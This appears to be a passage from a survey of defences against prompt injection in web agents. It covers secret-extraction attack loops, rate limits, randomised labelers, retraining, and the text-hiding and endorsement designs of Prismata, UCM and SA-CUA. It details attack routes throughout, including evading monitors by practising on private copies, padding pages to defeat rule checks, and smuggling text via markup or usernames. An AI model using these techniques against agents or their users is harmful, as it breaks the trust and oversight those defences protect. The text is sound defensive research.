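Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran the loop for up to 500 rounds. Most of them work at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. They put three secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot and had another copy of Gemini try to extract them. The attacker was the chatbot's user, so these were direct injections. Each round had ten attacks, and the five best went into the next round. In total, they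 ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations.

| Defence | Round of near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All layers except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |
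| Output filter alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All layers, including the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

Of these defences, input screening is the most similar to a labeler. A list of fixed patterns blocks common attacks, and then a Gemini classifier judges whatever remains. The defence failed after about 390 attacks, sooner than any other. No defended configuration leaked everything in the first 25 rounds, so a test that stopped at 250 attacks would have missed the problem.

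In each campaign that ended in a near-complete leak, the attacker's best score stayed low for a long time and then jumped. The jump doesn't prove that the attacker was learning, since a small constant chance of success $p$ per attempt would also produce a long run of failures and then a success. Some individual attacks are better evidence of learning. In one, the attacker noticed that the defence blocked one name for the system prompt but not another. It built a new request around the name that worked, which raised the score from 0.05 to 0.90.

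The output filter is a program that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. It had no detected leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks when used alone, or in three more when combined with all the other layers. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. They give three reasons for the result. The filter works the same way whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do. It always makes the same decision about the same response. And it only has to recognise a short list of known secrets, whereas an input screen has to recognise every possible way of asking for them.

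The experiment is a weak test of the filter, however, because the scoring program, like the filter, searched for exact text from the system prompt. The filter would already have blocked nearly anything that the scoring program would have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would have missed a secret that the chatbot had encoded or spelled out letter by letter.

Their conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is also too strong. All the other layers combined let through only fragments, in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and none of the fragments contained a secret.

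The filter's advantages apply only partly to a trust-derivation pipeline. Like the filter, Prismata's enforcement code is unaffected by persuasive text, but its list of trusted elements comes from a labeler that Eve may be able to mislead.

### Making the search harder

A designer can respond by making attempts slower, less informative or less likely to succeed. All three measures make an attack harder, some much more than others.

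#### Rate limits

If shopping.com allows each account to post or edit five reviews a day, one account needs a month to make 150 attempts and about two months to make 320. Eve can shorten this by opening more accounts. She can also do most of her searching on a private copy, where the limit doesn't apply, and post only the finished review.

Rate limits are therefore most useful when Eve can't make a good copy of the labeler, for instance because it is a privately trained model that runs only on a company's servers. Shi and colleagues assumed that their attacker faced no rate limits or monitoring, so their results don't measure how well such controls work. The effect could be large, though, because their most successful attack on Gemini 2.5 made 2,160 queries, which would take more than a year at five a day.

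#### Hiding feedback

A defence can return the same message whether it has hidden a review, blocked a click or found nothing wrong. Eve then can't tell which failed attempts came close, so she needs more attempts or a copy of the defence that reveals more. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of hiding an agent's reasoning from an attacker driven by Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 150 queries, resistance rose from 92% to 100% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 61% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by only two percentage points for the two older Gemini models. Hiding the reasoning is worth doing, but the stronger attacker still broke Argon in 13% of scenarios without seeing it.

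Hiding feedback also makes things harder for honest people. Alice may want to know why a button has disappeared, and a developer needs explanations to find incorrect labels. One compromise is to keep detailed explanations in logs that only the developer can read.

#### Detecting repeated probes

An operator could look for signs of the search, such as dozens of similar reviews in one place, or an account that edits its review every time its own agent visits. To avoid detection, Eve would have to use several accounts, space out her attempts and vary her texts. An automated attacker already varies its texts. Deep and colleagues used over 40 strategies, from impersonating an authority to disguising the request as a programming task, so their attacks had little wording in common.

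Monitoring can't detect what Eve does on her own computer. If she practises there first, she may post only two or three reviews to the real site, which is normal for a customer. If the monitor is another model that reads her text, she can include a copy of it in her practice loop.

#### Randomised labelers

For each visit, the operator could pick a labeler at random from several models or prompts. Eve would then need a review that works on most of them. If there are five and she tests every version on all five, her search takes five times as many tests.

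But she may not need most of them. Suppose her review gets a trusted label on only 5% of visits. If 100 agents visit the page, the chance that at least one of them receives the review as trusted is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

The independence assumption is reasonable here because each visit uses a new random choice. Randomisation protects Alice on most of her visits, but it doesn't stop Eve from reaching somebody. Varying answers also help Eve score her attempts, as described above. If labels are cached, a wrong label is reused on later visits without a new random choice.

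Shi and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They tested a defence in which another model paraphrases untrusted text before the agent reads it, so that the attacker no longer controls the exact words. The defence was only marginally effective, even against attacks they had optimised without it in place.

#### Retraining

Adversarial training makes Eve's old attacks less useful and forces her to search for new ones. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of attacks that had worked on earlier versions. On one set of old attacks, the success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. They then searched for new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and in a scenario where the attacker hides text in a calendar event, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.0.

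Retraining helped more in other cases. When the attacker used email, which was part of the training data, the same method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. The success rate of a method that appends random-looking tokens fell from 74.8% to 4.2% with email, and the method stopped working entirely with calendar events. Retraining seems to work well against random-looking text but much less reliably against natural language, which is what Eve would put in a review.

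Retraining can also make a detector flag too much harmless content. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the detector WARD on their pop-up pages, and the attack's success rate against agents that read page elements fell from 87.0% to 0%. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups from the same sites rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The 87.0% was measured on unrevised pop-ups, so the drop to 0% doesn't show that the retrained detector would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

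The choice of training method can depend on whether the test is adaptive. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of teaching a model to treat an attacked prompt like a clean one. One method trains the model to give the answer that it originally gave to the clean prompt. The other makes the model's internal state just before it answers match the state for the clean prompt, by minimising

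$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\theta}(x_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_{\theta}$ is the internal state of the model being trained, $h_{\theta_0}$ is the original model's internal state, $\ell$ is a layer, and $t$ is one of the last few token positions, which are the same in both prompts.

In one set of fixed attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4% succeeded after training on answers, compared with 29.6% after training on internal states. But when Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker against each version of the model, training on answers did worse, with 57.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 37.0%. They were protecting a model that carries out tasks, but a developer could train a labeler the same way, using pairs of pages that differ only in what customers wrote. The developer would need a new adaptive attack to find out which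 method worked better.

Combining retraining with another defence can help more than either does alone. When Shi and colleagues also gave the retrained Gemini 2.5 a written warning not to reveal private information, the success rate of the calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, the rate for Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%. However, the warning can also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to. At 6.2%, a single text still works in about one conversation in sixteen, which is enough for an attacker who can put it where many agents will read it.

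## Hiding attacker text from the labeler

Every attack described so far works only if the labeler reads Eve's words. If the labeler never receives them, revising her review doesn't change its input. Prismata, UCM and SA-CUA all try to assign labels before a model reads text that an attacker could have written. Prismata gives its models the real text of a few elements and nothing else from the page, while UCM and SA-CUA give theirs the structure of the whole page without the text.

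### Injection-free labels

Villa, Tan and colleagues call a label injection-free if the labeler chose it without receiving any untrusted content from the element's critical path. Prismata's labelers receive only critical-path content from the page, so an injection-free label doesn't depend on Eve's words.

Such a label can still be wrong. For example, a model might decide that a "Change delivery address" button is part of ordering a bow tie, even though Alice never asked for a new address. Eve can't cause that error, so she can only look for places where the labeler already makes one.

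Hiding Eve's text from the labeler makes her search much smaller. She could word a review in endless ways, but shopping.com has a limited number of places where customers can write and buttons worth clicking. The developer can check these first and correct the labeler's errors. Accuracy tests also become more useful, because the labeler's input is the same during an attack as on an ordinary day. Eve can still choose the place where the labeler does worst, so the developer should look at the worst result rather than the average.

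### Prismata's three cases

Suppose Eve wants Alice's agent to click an element $e$. The elements from the root of the page down to $e$ are

$$\text{path}(e) = (e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n), \qquad e_n = e.$$

How well Prismata protects $e$ depends on where Eve's text is in relation to this path.

If her text is off the path, the action gate protects $e$. The gate's decision depends only on the path and the task:

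$$\text{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e) = \text{ActionGate}(\text{path}(e), \text{task}).$$

The path to Alice's account settings button is the same whether or not Eve has posted a review, so the review can't affect the gate's answer. Even if the model's answers vary from run to run, the review can't change their probabilities. Prismata takes the lower of two permissions, so no other error can give the button a higher permission than the gate allows.

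If a structural cue comes before Eve's text on the path, Biba parsing provides the protection. An example is the "Reply" button on Eve's own review card. The cue, such as the class name "review-card", is at depth $j$, and Eve's text first appears at a greater depth $k$. When the model labels layer $j$, its input is $(e_1, \dots, e_j)$, which doesn't include $e_k$. If it recognises the cue, code marks everything further down as untrusted and never passes $e_k$ to the parser. The action gate does read the whole path, so Eve's text may lead it to accept replying to her as part of buying a bow tie, but Biba parsing has already limited the button to read-only.

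The argument only works if the model recognises the cue. If the model takes "review-card" for part of the shop's layout, it moves on to the next layer and eventually reads Eve's text. Her text can't influence the label of the review card, but a wrong label there exposes every decision below it to injection.

If Eve's text is on the path and no cue comes first, neither mechanism can rule out her influence. Suppose shopping.com lets customers publish wish lists, stores each list's title in the element that encloses an "Order everything" button, and uses meaningless strings as class names. Both the gate and the parser would read Eve's title before any cue. Villa, Tan and colleagues don't claim that the label is injection-free in this case, but they point out that the models may still answer correctly and that Eve can only affect elements below her text. The account settings button stays protected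 even if she fools both models about the wish list.

### How often no cue comes first

Whether this gap matters depends on how websites are built, so Villa, Tan and colleagues studied 5,664 pages. Half came from the Common Crawl web archive, one from each of 2,832 popular domains, and half from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. One language model marked every element controlled by users, hosted sellers or outside companies. For each marked element, a second model read the path from the page's root and looked for the first cue that the content was untrusted.

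| Paths to untrusted content | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% |
| With something below that an agent could click or fill in | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Of those, without a cue before the clickable element | 94 | 0.10% |
| Of those, not an ordinary link | 15 | 0.017% |

Cues are frequent because of how developers build web pages. Developers usually put headings before the content they describe, which accessibility standards encourage, and search engines rank clearly structured pages higher. Many developers also build pages from reusable components with descriptive names.

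The 0.10% figure understates the gap, because nearly 99% of the paths have nothing clickable below the untrusted content and so could never have given Eve control of a button. The 94 paths are 8.7% of the 1,086 that could have.

Even 8.7% is a frequency, and Eve chooses where to write. The 94 paths are on at most 94 of the pages, so at least 98% of the sampled pages had no such path. That is encouraging for any one page, but each Common Crawl domain contributed only one. A shop also has seller profiles, wish lists, question pages and order histories. If 1% of page types had an unprotected path, independently of each other, a site with 50 types would have at least one about 39% of the time:

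$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

The sample may also leave out some of the most valuable pages. Common Crawl archives what a visitor without an account receives, but Alice's agent is logged in, and buttons for replying, sending messages or changing settings often appear only after a login. The Mind2Web pages partly make up for this because they come from people carrying out tasks.

#### Leaving out the links

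The drop from 94 to 15 comes from excluding 79 ordinary links, and it needs more justification than the rest of the table. Villa, Tan and colleagues exclude links within a site because, by web convention, following one should not change anything on the site, so it can't carry out Eve's action. They exclude links to other sites because those are outside the kind of attack they set out to prevent.

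Some sites break the convention by letting people unsubscribe or log out by following a link. A link to another site can also do harm, even if it is out of scope. In the main tests of Prismata, the attacks try to lure the agent to a malicious website, and a click on a malicious link counts as a successful attack, so 94 is the better count by that standard.

#### Models as annotators

Language models produced the annotations, so the figures include the models' errors. Villa, Tan and colleagues adjusted the first model's prompt by comparing its output with pages they had checked by hand, but they give no error rate for either model. The first model may have mistaken some untrusted content for the developer's, and that content would be missing from the 90,408.

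The second model's errors could matter more. It found cues on 992 of the 1,086 paths. If the cues on 5% of those 992 paths were too faint for Prismata's labeler to detect, the number of unprotected paths would rise from 94 to about 144, or 13% of the total. The labeler's task is also harder than the second model's, because the labeler receives one layer at a time and has to recognise a cue without knowing what comes next.

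The count excludes plain text such as Eve's review. The second model looked for cues before such text too, but the published figures don't include the results. The share of this text with no cue before it would be the most useful number for estimating how often an agent reads an injection that Prismata should have removed.

### UCM: structure without text

Nikolić and colleagues avoid the problem of missing cues by removing all text before the model reads the page. Code replaces each piece of text with its length, so a post title of 79 characters becomes "[text:length:79]". It also anonymises links and image descriptions and deletes scripts. Tags, class names, ids and the nesting of elements remain.

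A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the tests) receives this skeleton and a short description of the site, for example, that hotel owners write the listings on Booking.com. It returns selectors for the regions that outsiders can write in. The model then gets two follow-up prompts to check for anything it missed. Code applies the selectors to the real page and replaces every matching element with a placeholder. The agent can query a quarantined model about a placeholder, but normally receives only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list.

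Hiding text from the model also removes some of the developer's text. A "Customer Reviews" heading would have helped the model identify the content below it, but the model sees only that there is a heading of 16 characters. On Booking.com, most class names are strings such as "ss133neaa", so the model had to rely on a few meaningful attributes and the layout.

Nikolić and colleagues compared the selectors with their own hand-written ones on three sites. They grouped elements by tag and class name and counted each group once. The table shows two error rates calculated from their average counts.

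| Site | Untrusted groups left visible | Hidden groups that were trusted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 6.9% | 16.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 10.5% | 21.0% | 0.840 |

The Reddit result is excellent. On the other two sites, Nikolić and colleagues call the amount of missed content low, which is fair for a first attempt without human labels. But it isn't low enough for a security guarantee, which they say requires a correct label on every element. Missing one group can also expose a lot of text. If "review title" is missed, the agent will read the title of every review on the site.

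A test of UCM on GitLab measured the effect of a single wrong label by marking an issue's description as trusted and putting prompt injections in it. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 17% against an agent without a defence and 8% against one with a written warning. The margins of error overlap, and UCM's agent also had a warning in its prompt, so the warning may explain most of the remaining protection.

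### SA-CUA: everything hidden by default

Seip and colleagues also replace text with lengths, but they ask the model which regions to reveal. Everything else on the screen stays black.

The order in which the model receives information also matters. It first receives only the site's hostname and category, and describes who runs the site and where users could write. Then it receives the accessibility tree without the text and proposes rules that grant trust. Code reports how many elements each rule covers, and the model revises the rules. The model reads the real text only in a final audit, which can only remove rules.

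Hiding by default also protects against gaps in the accessibility tree. On some sites, the tree omits visible content. A region with no entry in the tree can't match a rule, so the agent never receives it. On some sites, the tree also places an element under a parent from a different part of the page. On Amazon, for example, a grid of products appears under a legal disclaimer. So SA-CUA extends a parent's trust only to elements inside the parent's area on the screen.

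#### The comparison with UCM

Seip and colleagues labelled 160 screen captures by hand and used the 115 web captures to compare the two methods. They separated free text from values such as dates and prices, which are too restricted to carry an instruction.

| Model that wrote the rules | Method | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 76.9% |
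| Qwen3.8-27B | UCM | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | UCM | 36.7% | 4.7% |

SA-CUA revealed 23% to 44% of the trusted content and no untrusted free text. The last column is essential because a program that blacked out the whole screen would also leave no untrusted text visible. The stronger model made SA-CUA considerably more useful without making it less secure.

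Hiding content makes the agent complete fewer tasks. On 99 harmless tasks from UCM's own test sites, SA-CUA completed about half, while an unprotected agent completed more than 90%. Hiding too much content is not the only cause, because some of the tasks depend on untrusted information that SA-CUA cannot verify.

UCM's error rates here are several times higher than those Nikolić and colleagues measured. Differences between the tests could explain this. Seip and colleagues counted individual items on the screen instead of groups of elements, used other models and included many more sites. They also used their own broad definition of user-generated content, which covers even timestamps. This definition favours SA-CUA in both columns because it adds items that UCM wasn't designed to hide and means that fewer of the items SA-CUA hides count as mistakes.

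The effect is clearest for restricted values. UCM left over 93% of the untrusted ones visible, but its model is prompted not to mark scores and counts that the site calculates. The definition probably explains less of the gap in free text. Nobody seems to have tested both methods under UCM's definition, so the size of SA-CUA's advantage is uncertain. We can be more confident that it has some advantage, because a region the model overlooks stays visible under UCM but hidden under SA-CUA.

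#### How solid the zero is

The corpus contains 6,467 untrusted free-text items, including those in desktop applications. If these were independent random draws, finding no leaks among them would put the true leak rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But they are not independent, because they come from a few dozen sites and applications and often share a layout. Eve would also search for items that do leak.

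The zero also depends on the audit, the one step in which a model reads text that Eve may have written. Seip and colleagues scored the rules from GPT-5.6-Luna before and after the audit. The number of visible free-text items fell from six to zero, but the share of trusted content hidden across all 160 captures rose from 54.7% to 61.8%. If Eve's text could always stop the audit from deleting a rule, those six items, or 0.09% of the total, would be visible again. That is still far below UCM's rates, so removing the text and hiding by default must account for most of the difference.

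Rules also have to work on pages the model has never processed. Seip and colleagues group a site's pages by URL pattern, so all forum posts share one set of rules. When they applied rules from one page to another with the same pattern, the rules exposed no untrusted free text but hid 63.8% of trusted content, up from 56.3%. Rules from a page with a different pattern exposed 4.8% of the untrusted free text.

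SA-CUA is supposed to write new rules when it finds no match, but its detailed description also includes looser matches, such as pages whose addresses start the same way, and finally a site-wide default. If one of these applies the rules for one kind of page to another, the 4.8% is a better guide than the zero. A stricter design would accept only an exact pattern match and write new rules otherwise. The extra token use should be manageable, since writing a set of rules takes less than a fifth of the tokens of a typical successful task, and later visits can reuse the rules.

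### What the attacker still controls

Nikolić and colleagues claim that removing the text prevents anyone from manipulating the labelling. This is too strong, because the attacker still supplies part of the skeleton. Under a strict reading, a label that depends on the length of Eve's review isn't injection-free.

| Decision | What the model receives | What Eve can influence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prismata's action gate | The task and one element's path | Her own text, if it is on that path |
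| Prismata's Biba parsing | The path, one layer at a time | Her own text, if the model finds no cue before it |
| UCM's selectors | Page structure and text lengths | Lengths, number of elements, permitted markup, names copied into the structure |
| SA-CUA's proposed rules | Accessibility tree and text lengths | The same |
| SA-CUA's audit | The full text of regions proposed as trusted | Her own text in those regions, but only to remove trust |

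#### Lengths and numbers of elements

If a review can have up to 5,000 characters, its length can carry about 12 bits of information. The lengths of ten reviews can carry about 123 bits, enough to spell out 26 letters. But nothing prompts a labeler to decode lengths into letters, so Eve is unlikely to get an instruction across with them.

Imitation is more plausible. In the skeleton, a menu is a series of short texts and a review is usually one long text. Eve could post a dozen reviews of four to ten characters each to make the review section look more like a menu. The labeler could still identify the section by its class names and position on the page. Neither research group tested this attack.

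Eve can also get a bad rule past a safety check by adding items to the page. SA-CUA's code discards any rule that would reveal more than half of the items on a page, since a rule that broad is probably a mistake. Suppose a bad rule covers 60 of 100 items, including a box where sellers can write. The code would discard it. But if Eve adds 30 comments elsewhere on the page, the rule covers 60 of 130 items, or 46%, and passes the check. This works only if the model proposes the bad rule on its own and the audit misses it.

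#### Names that users choose

Usernames and project names usually appear as text, which both systems remove. They survive if the site copies them into an id or a class name. If shopping.com built each review's class name from the reviewer's username, Eve could register a username that looked like part of the shop's header.

This could affect SA-CUA's stored rules as well as the model that writes them. A rule can include a string that an element's class names must contain. If Eve's username contains that string, her review could match a rule meant for a toolbar. The username alone would often not be enough, because the rule also specifies the element's role and may specify its ancestors. Code could remove most of the remaining risk by requiring an exact match and rejecting class names that vary between users.

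Attackers could exploit names even if every label is correct. In UCM, an agent adding a colleague to a project can't read the hidden usernames, so it uses the quarantined model to check whether each one belongs to the right person. Nikolić and colleagues describe how an attacker could register a similar username that includes a claim to be the right person. If the quarantined model accepted the claim, the agent would add the attacker.

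#### Markup that users may write

Many sites let people format their posts with headings, lists, tables and links. The words disappear from the skeleton, but the tags remain.

UCM prompts the model to select the smallest elements that contain untrusted text and to avoid larger containers. Suppose the model wrote its selectors for a forum page where every post consisted of ordinary paragraphs. If one selector matches only paragraphs within a post, Eve can put her text in a table, and the agent will read it. A selector for the whole post would have hidden the table too. SA-CUA hides any table that no rule covers, but a careless rule that marks every list on a page as trusted would also mark Eve's list as trusted.

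The attacker does not have to persuade the labeler, which may have made no mistakes on the page it received. To prevent this attack, developers could generate test pages that use every kind of markup the site allows and check that the selectors hide all of it.

#### Making the agent useless

Eve can also use these defences to hide content from Alice's agent. SA-CUA treats a trusted item as untrusted if it contains text of four or more characters that also appears in an untrusted item. This rule stops Eve from getting her words into a trusted place by having the site repeat them there. But it also seems to let a review containing "Add to cart" hide the real button.

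Nikolić and colleagues leave attacks on availability out of their threat model, and Seip and colleagues treat over-hiding as reducing usefulness, not security. Both choices are reasonable for the bow tie purchase, because a failed purchase is much better than a stolen account. Over-hiding would matter more on a site where a competitor could benefit from making agents fail.

### Hand-written rules and Chrome's alignment critic

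Secure-CUA uses hand-written rules, so it has no labeler to mislead. The person writing the rules can open the page, read the heading "Customer Reviews" and look at some reviews, which is easier than working from lengths.

Eve can still exploit page structure against hand-written rules, in much the same way as against rules written by a model. For example, a site might copy usernames into class names, or a rule for comments might fail to cover tables. Removing the labeler eliminates the risk that a model misjudges the page, but a pattern can still match the wrong elements.

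According to Nikolić and colleagues, Google's design for Chrome hides web content from the alignment critic, a different kind of model that vets each proposed action. Eve therefore can't use her review to address the critic, though she could use it to address a guard that reads the page.

Hiding the page from the critic blocks direct injections, but the agent has still read the page, and the critic judges the action the agent proposes. If Eve gets the agent to open an address or send a message that she wrote, her words could reach the critic as part of that action. The more of the action the critic receives, the more she can convey. A request to click "Reset password" gives her almost no room, while the full text of a message gives her plenty.

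A critic that never reads the attacker's text can recognise that resetting a password has nothing to do with buying a bow tie. It has more difficulty with an action that fits the task, such as ordering from the wrong seller, because it can't check the page to see where the agent got the seller's name.

The critic also doesn't label the page, so it can't keep Eve's review away from the agent. Another part of Chrome's design withholds embedded frames from the agent if they come from origins unrelated to the user's task. This can hide an advertisement that another company serves in its own frame. But Eve's review is part of shopping.com's own page, so the agent still reads it.

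## Limiting the damage of a wrong label

Keeping Eve's words from the labeler doesn't prevent every wrong label. A page may have no cue before her text, a class name may contain her username, and a model can mislabel a page that nobody has attacked. Designers therefore also limit what can happen after a wrong label. The limits are rules in ordinary code, so Eve can't get around them with persuasive text, but each one depends on some other decision being right.

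### Labels that can only fall

In Prismata, no element can have a higher label than its parent. If $\ell(e_j)$ is the label of the $j$-th element on a path, then

$$\ell(e_n) \le \min\{\ell(e_1), \dots, \ell(e_{n-1})\}.$$

Suppose Eve's text first appears at $e_k$. Code has already locked the labels above that point, so she can't get a higher label than that of $e_{k-1}$ for anything below it. For example, her review on shopping.com is inside a section that the parser has labelled as user content. Even if a model believed that the shop had written the review, its label would still be user content.

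This cap doesn't help if every label above Eve's text is already at the highest level, as in the earlier example of a wish list with no cue before its title. The rule also spreads the error when a label is too low. If the parser mistakes the page's main container for an advertisement, everything inside it becomes untrusted, and Alice's agent may lose the whole page.

SA-CUA uses a similar rule for terminal windows, except that trust falls over time. The agent can read a terminal until a command prints something the user didn't write, such as the contents of a downloaded file. From then on, code masks the terminal.

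*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that delegate work to other agents. Each agent has a grant that lists a purpose and the kinds of data, operations and destinations it may use. Code rejects any new grant that contains something the delegating agent's own grant lacks. For example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract can ask a helper to format the summary, but can't let the helper send it to an outside web address unless the summarising agent's own grant includes that address. If the user cancels the task, the helper's grant ends too. But if the first grant is too broad, the grants derived from it can be too broad as well.

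### The stricter of two decisions

As explained earlier, a clickable element in Prismata becomes over-permissive only if the action gate and Biba parsing both err in Eve's favour. If $G$ is the gate's error and $B$ the parser's, then

$$\Pr[G \cap B] \le \min(\Pr[G], \Pr[B]).$$

This holds even if the errors are correlated. For example, Eve may be able to make the gate err every time on the "Reply" button of her review card, because the gate reads her review. But the parser should stop at the card's class name. If it misses 2% of such cues, at most 2% of reply buttons become over-permissive, however persuasive her reviews are. She can still look for sites where the parser misses the cue.

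The bound is useless if Eve can push both probabilities close to 1, which she may be able to do when the same text is an input to both decisions. In the wish list example, she needs a title that makes the "Order everything" button seem relevant to Alice's task and appear to come from the shop. That is harder than fooling one model, but she can score each attempt on both goals. Giving the two decisions different inputs would help more than using a different model for each.

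Keeping Eve's text out of a model's input is not enough if the decision also relies on a label she can influence. Prismata's policy model receives only the task, so her text can't change its answer about whether buying a bow tie requires customer reviews. But code applies that answer using the origin labels that the parser assigned. If Eve gets the parser to label her text as the developer's, a rule that removes user content won't remove it.

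SA-CUA has less protection than Prismata, which can show text without allowing clicks. SA-CUA's code allows clicks wherever the screen is unmasked, so one wrong rule both reveals Eve's text and lets the agent click on it.

### Removal-only checks

A model that has read Eve's text can still do useful work if code only lets it remove trust. SA-CUA's audit works this way. If it deletes a set of rules $D$ from the proposed set $R$, what remains is

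$$R \setminus D \subseteq R.$$

Eve may be able to influence $D$, but the most trust she can preserve is $R$, by preventing every deletion. A designer can therefore measure this worst case by switching the audit off, without searching for an attack. In the tests described earlier, switching it off exposed six pieces of untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues warned against upgrading a document's trust label because a classifier found no injection in it. The same classifier could safely downgrade a document labelled trusted. If Eve fooled it, the document would only keep the trust it already had. But she could also trigger the classifier to make the agent lose content it needs.

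### Hiding by default

SA-CUA also hides any content that no rule covers, so a missing rule reduces usefulness instead of security. This protection depends on its exceptions being safe. SA-CUA reveals recognised cookie-consent banners, files that the user created, and short values that match one of 24 patterns, such as prices, dates and ratings. Code doesn't apply the exception for short values if it would also reveal other elements in the same row or column, because an attacker could otherwise spread a sentence over several cells.

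A price can't carry an instruction, but a dishonest seller can still choose it to influence the agent. Seip and colleagues themselves argue that a single bit of untrusted information can steer an agent towards a harmful action. The exception for short values therefore gives up some protection to make the agent more useful.

### Endorsement

The rules so far lower trust or keep it low, but many tasks require an agent to act on something it found in untrusted content. Endorsement raises a value's label from untrusted to trusted after a check. If Eve can influence the check, she can use endorsement to get around all the other limits.

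#### The robustness condition

Seip and colleagues take their condition for safe endorsement from Zdancewic and Myers (2001) and Myers and colleagues (2006). Under this condition, the value being checked may affect whether it matches the expected value, but it must not affect what the expected value is or how the two are compared.

Let $v$ be the value and $t$ the trusted information, such as Alice's request and her address book. A robust check first derives a set of acceptable values $E(t)$ without using $v$, and then accepts $v$ only if

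$$v \in E(t).$$

Whatever Eve writes, the agent gets either a member of $E(t)$ or nothing.

Asking a second language model whether $v$ looks right fails the condition, because $v$ is then part of the model's input. Eve can try different values until the model accepts one she wants. Seip and colleagues give the example of a package name that includes a claim to be the right package. Limits on length and permitted characters make her search harder, but $v$ still influences the check.

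#### Checking a package name

In their main example, a user wants to install a Python package for printing coloured text in a terminal, without naming one. The agent comes across a suggestion, termcolor, on a forum. SA-CUA then works as follows:

1. A quarantined model reads the post and returns the package name.
2. Code checks that the answer has the form of a package name and stores it in a variable. The planner, which is the model that chooses the agent's actions, receives the variable's name but not its contents.
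3. A component that has never received the answer derives the expected name from trusted information, such as what the planner knew before the task began.
4. Code puts both names into a standard form and compares them. If they match, the planner can read the name and use it in an install command.

If Eve edits the post to recommend a package she controls, the comparison fails and the agent doesn't install it.

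Reading the post can be useful even when the system can work out what to expect, because the expectation can be a set of values. For example, several packages print coloured text, and the post may help the agent choose among them. If $m$ packages are acceptable, Eve can choose any of them, so the check limits the damage only to what the worst package in the set can do.

Limiting the damage also depends on which sources count as trusted. Seip and colleagues let GitHub endorse code repositories, even though GitHub hosts content from the public and an attacker could in principle manipulate it. They accept this risk because some repositories can't be checked anywhere else.

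#### Values of the right type

Some defences let a quarantined model pass on a date, a number or a choice from a list without further checks. Seip and colleagues show why this isn't enough with 78 tasks in which the attacker's value has the same type as the correct one. In one of them, the user asks the agent to give a teammate access to a GitLab project. Two accounts with the same display name have requested access, and the attacker claims to be the teammate writing from a personal account. Both usernames are valid, so a type check would accept either. SA-CUA can take the expected username from the user's contact book, so the attacker's explanation doesn't affect the check.

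SA-CUA completed 50.9% of these runs with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner and 69.2% with GPT-5.6-Luna. The rest failed without harm. An unprotected agent completed 53.4% and 60.3% respectively, so endorsement reduced completion little or not at all on these tasks. However, Seip and colleagues designed every task so that the correct value was available from a trusted source, which won't always be true elsewhere.

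Shell commands need a more elaborate check, because no list of permitted characters would let the agent install a program but stop it from deleting a bank statement. SA-CUA splits a command into parts, such as the program, its options and the files or packages it acts on. The program has to match the one the planner specified, and each value needs its own check. Code rejects any command it can't parse, including loops and unknown programs.

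#### A failed check is also a signal

Eve can make an endorsement fail by supplying a wrong value. The failed check then gives the planner one bit of information that Eve controls. Seip and colleagues criticise other systems for letting single bits through, and the criticism also applies here. If the planner tries a riskier method after a failed check, Eve can push it towards that method. Over $n$ checks, she may be able to choose among as many as $2^n$ patterns of success and failure.

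*PerMIT* closes a similar channel in agents' long-term memory by giving the agent the same reply whether the untrusted memory contained nothing useful or the model reading it failed. This would be harder to do in SA-CUA, because its planner needs to be told whether it can use a value.

#### Tasks with no independent check

Some tasks provide nothing to compare a value with. For example, if a user asks an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, the only evidence that a laptop meets it may be the seller's description. Seip and colleagues regard such restrictions as a necessary trade-off for safety. SA-CUA also can't safely carry out a request to "follow the instructions on screen", because the untrusted content defines the whole task.

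SA-CUA uses a language model to catch requests of this second kind before the agent starts. The model checks whether the request describes every value precisely enough to endorse it, and if not, asks the user to be more specific. The user can describe the package without knowing it is called termcolor. But a request to install whatever package a forum thread recommends is too vague, because the thread is the only source of the name.

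#### Asking the user

A user can also provide the endorsement. In *PerMIT*, each confirmation covers one value and one tool, so approving an address for email doesn't approve it for payments. This limits the damage of a bad decision, but it doesn't fully meet the robustness condition, because the user sees the value before approving it and may also have read Eve's explanation of why it is right. *PerMIT* records everything shown to the user that an attacker could have influenced, but this doesn't make the user harder to fool.

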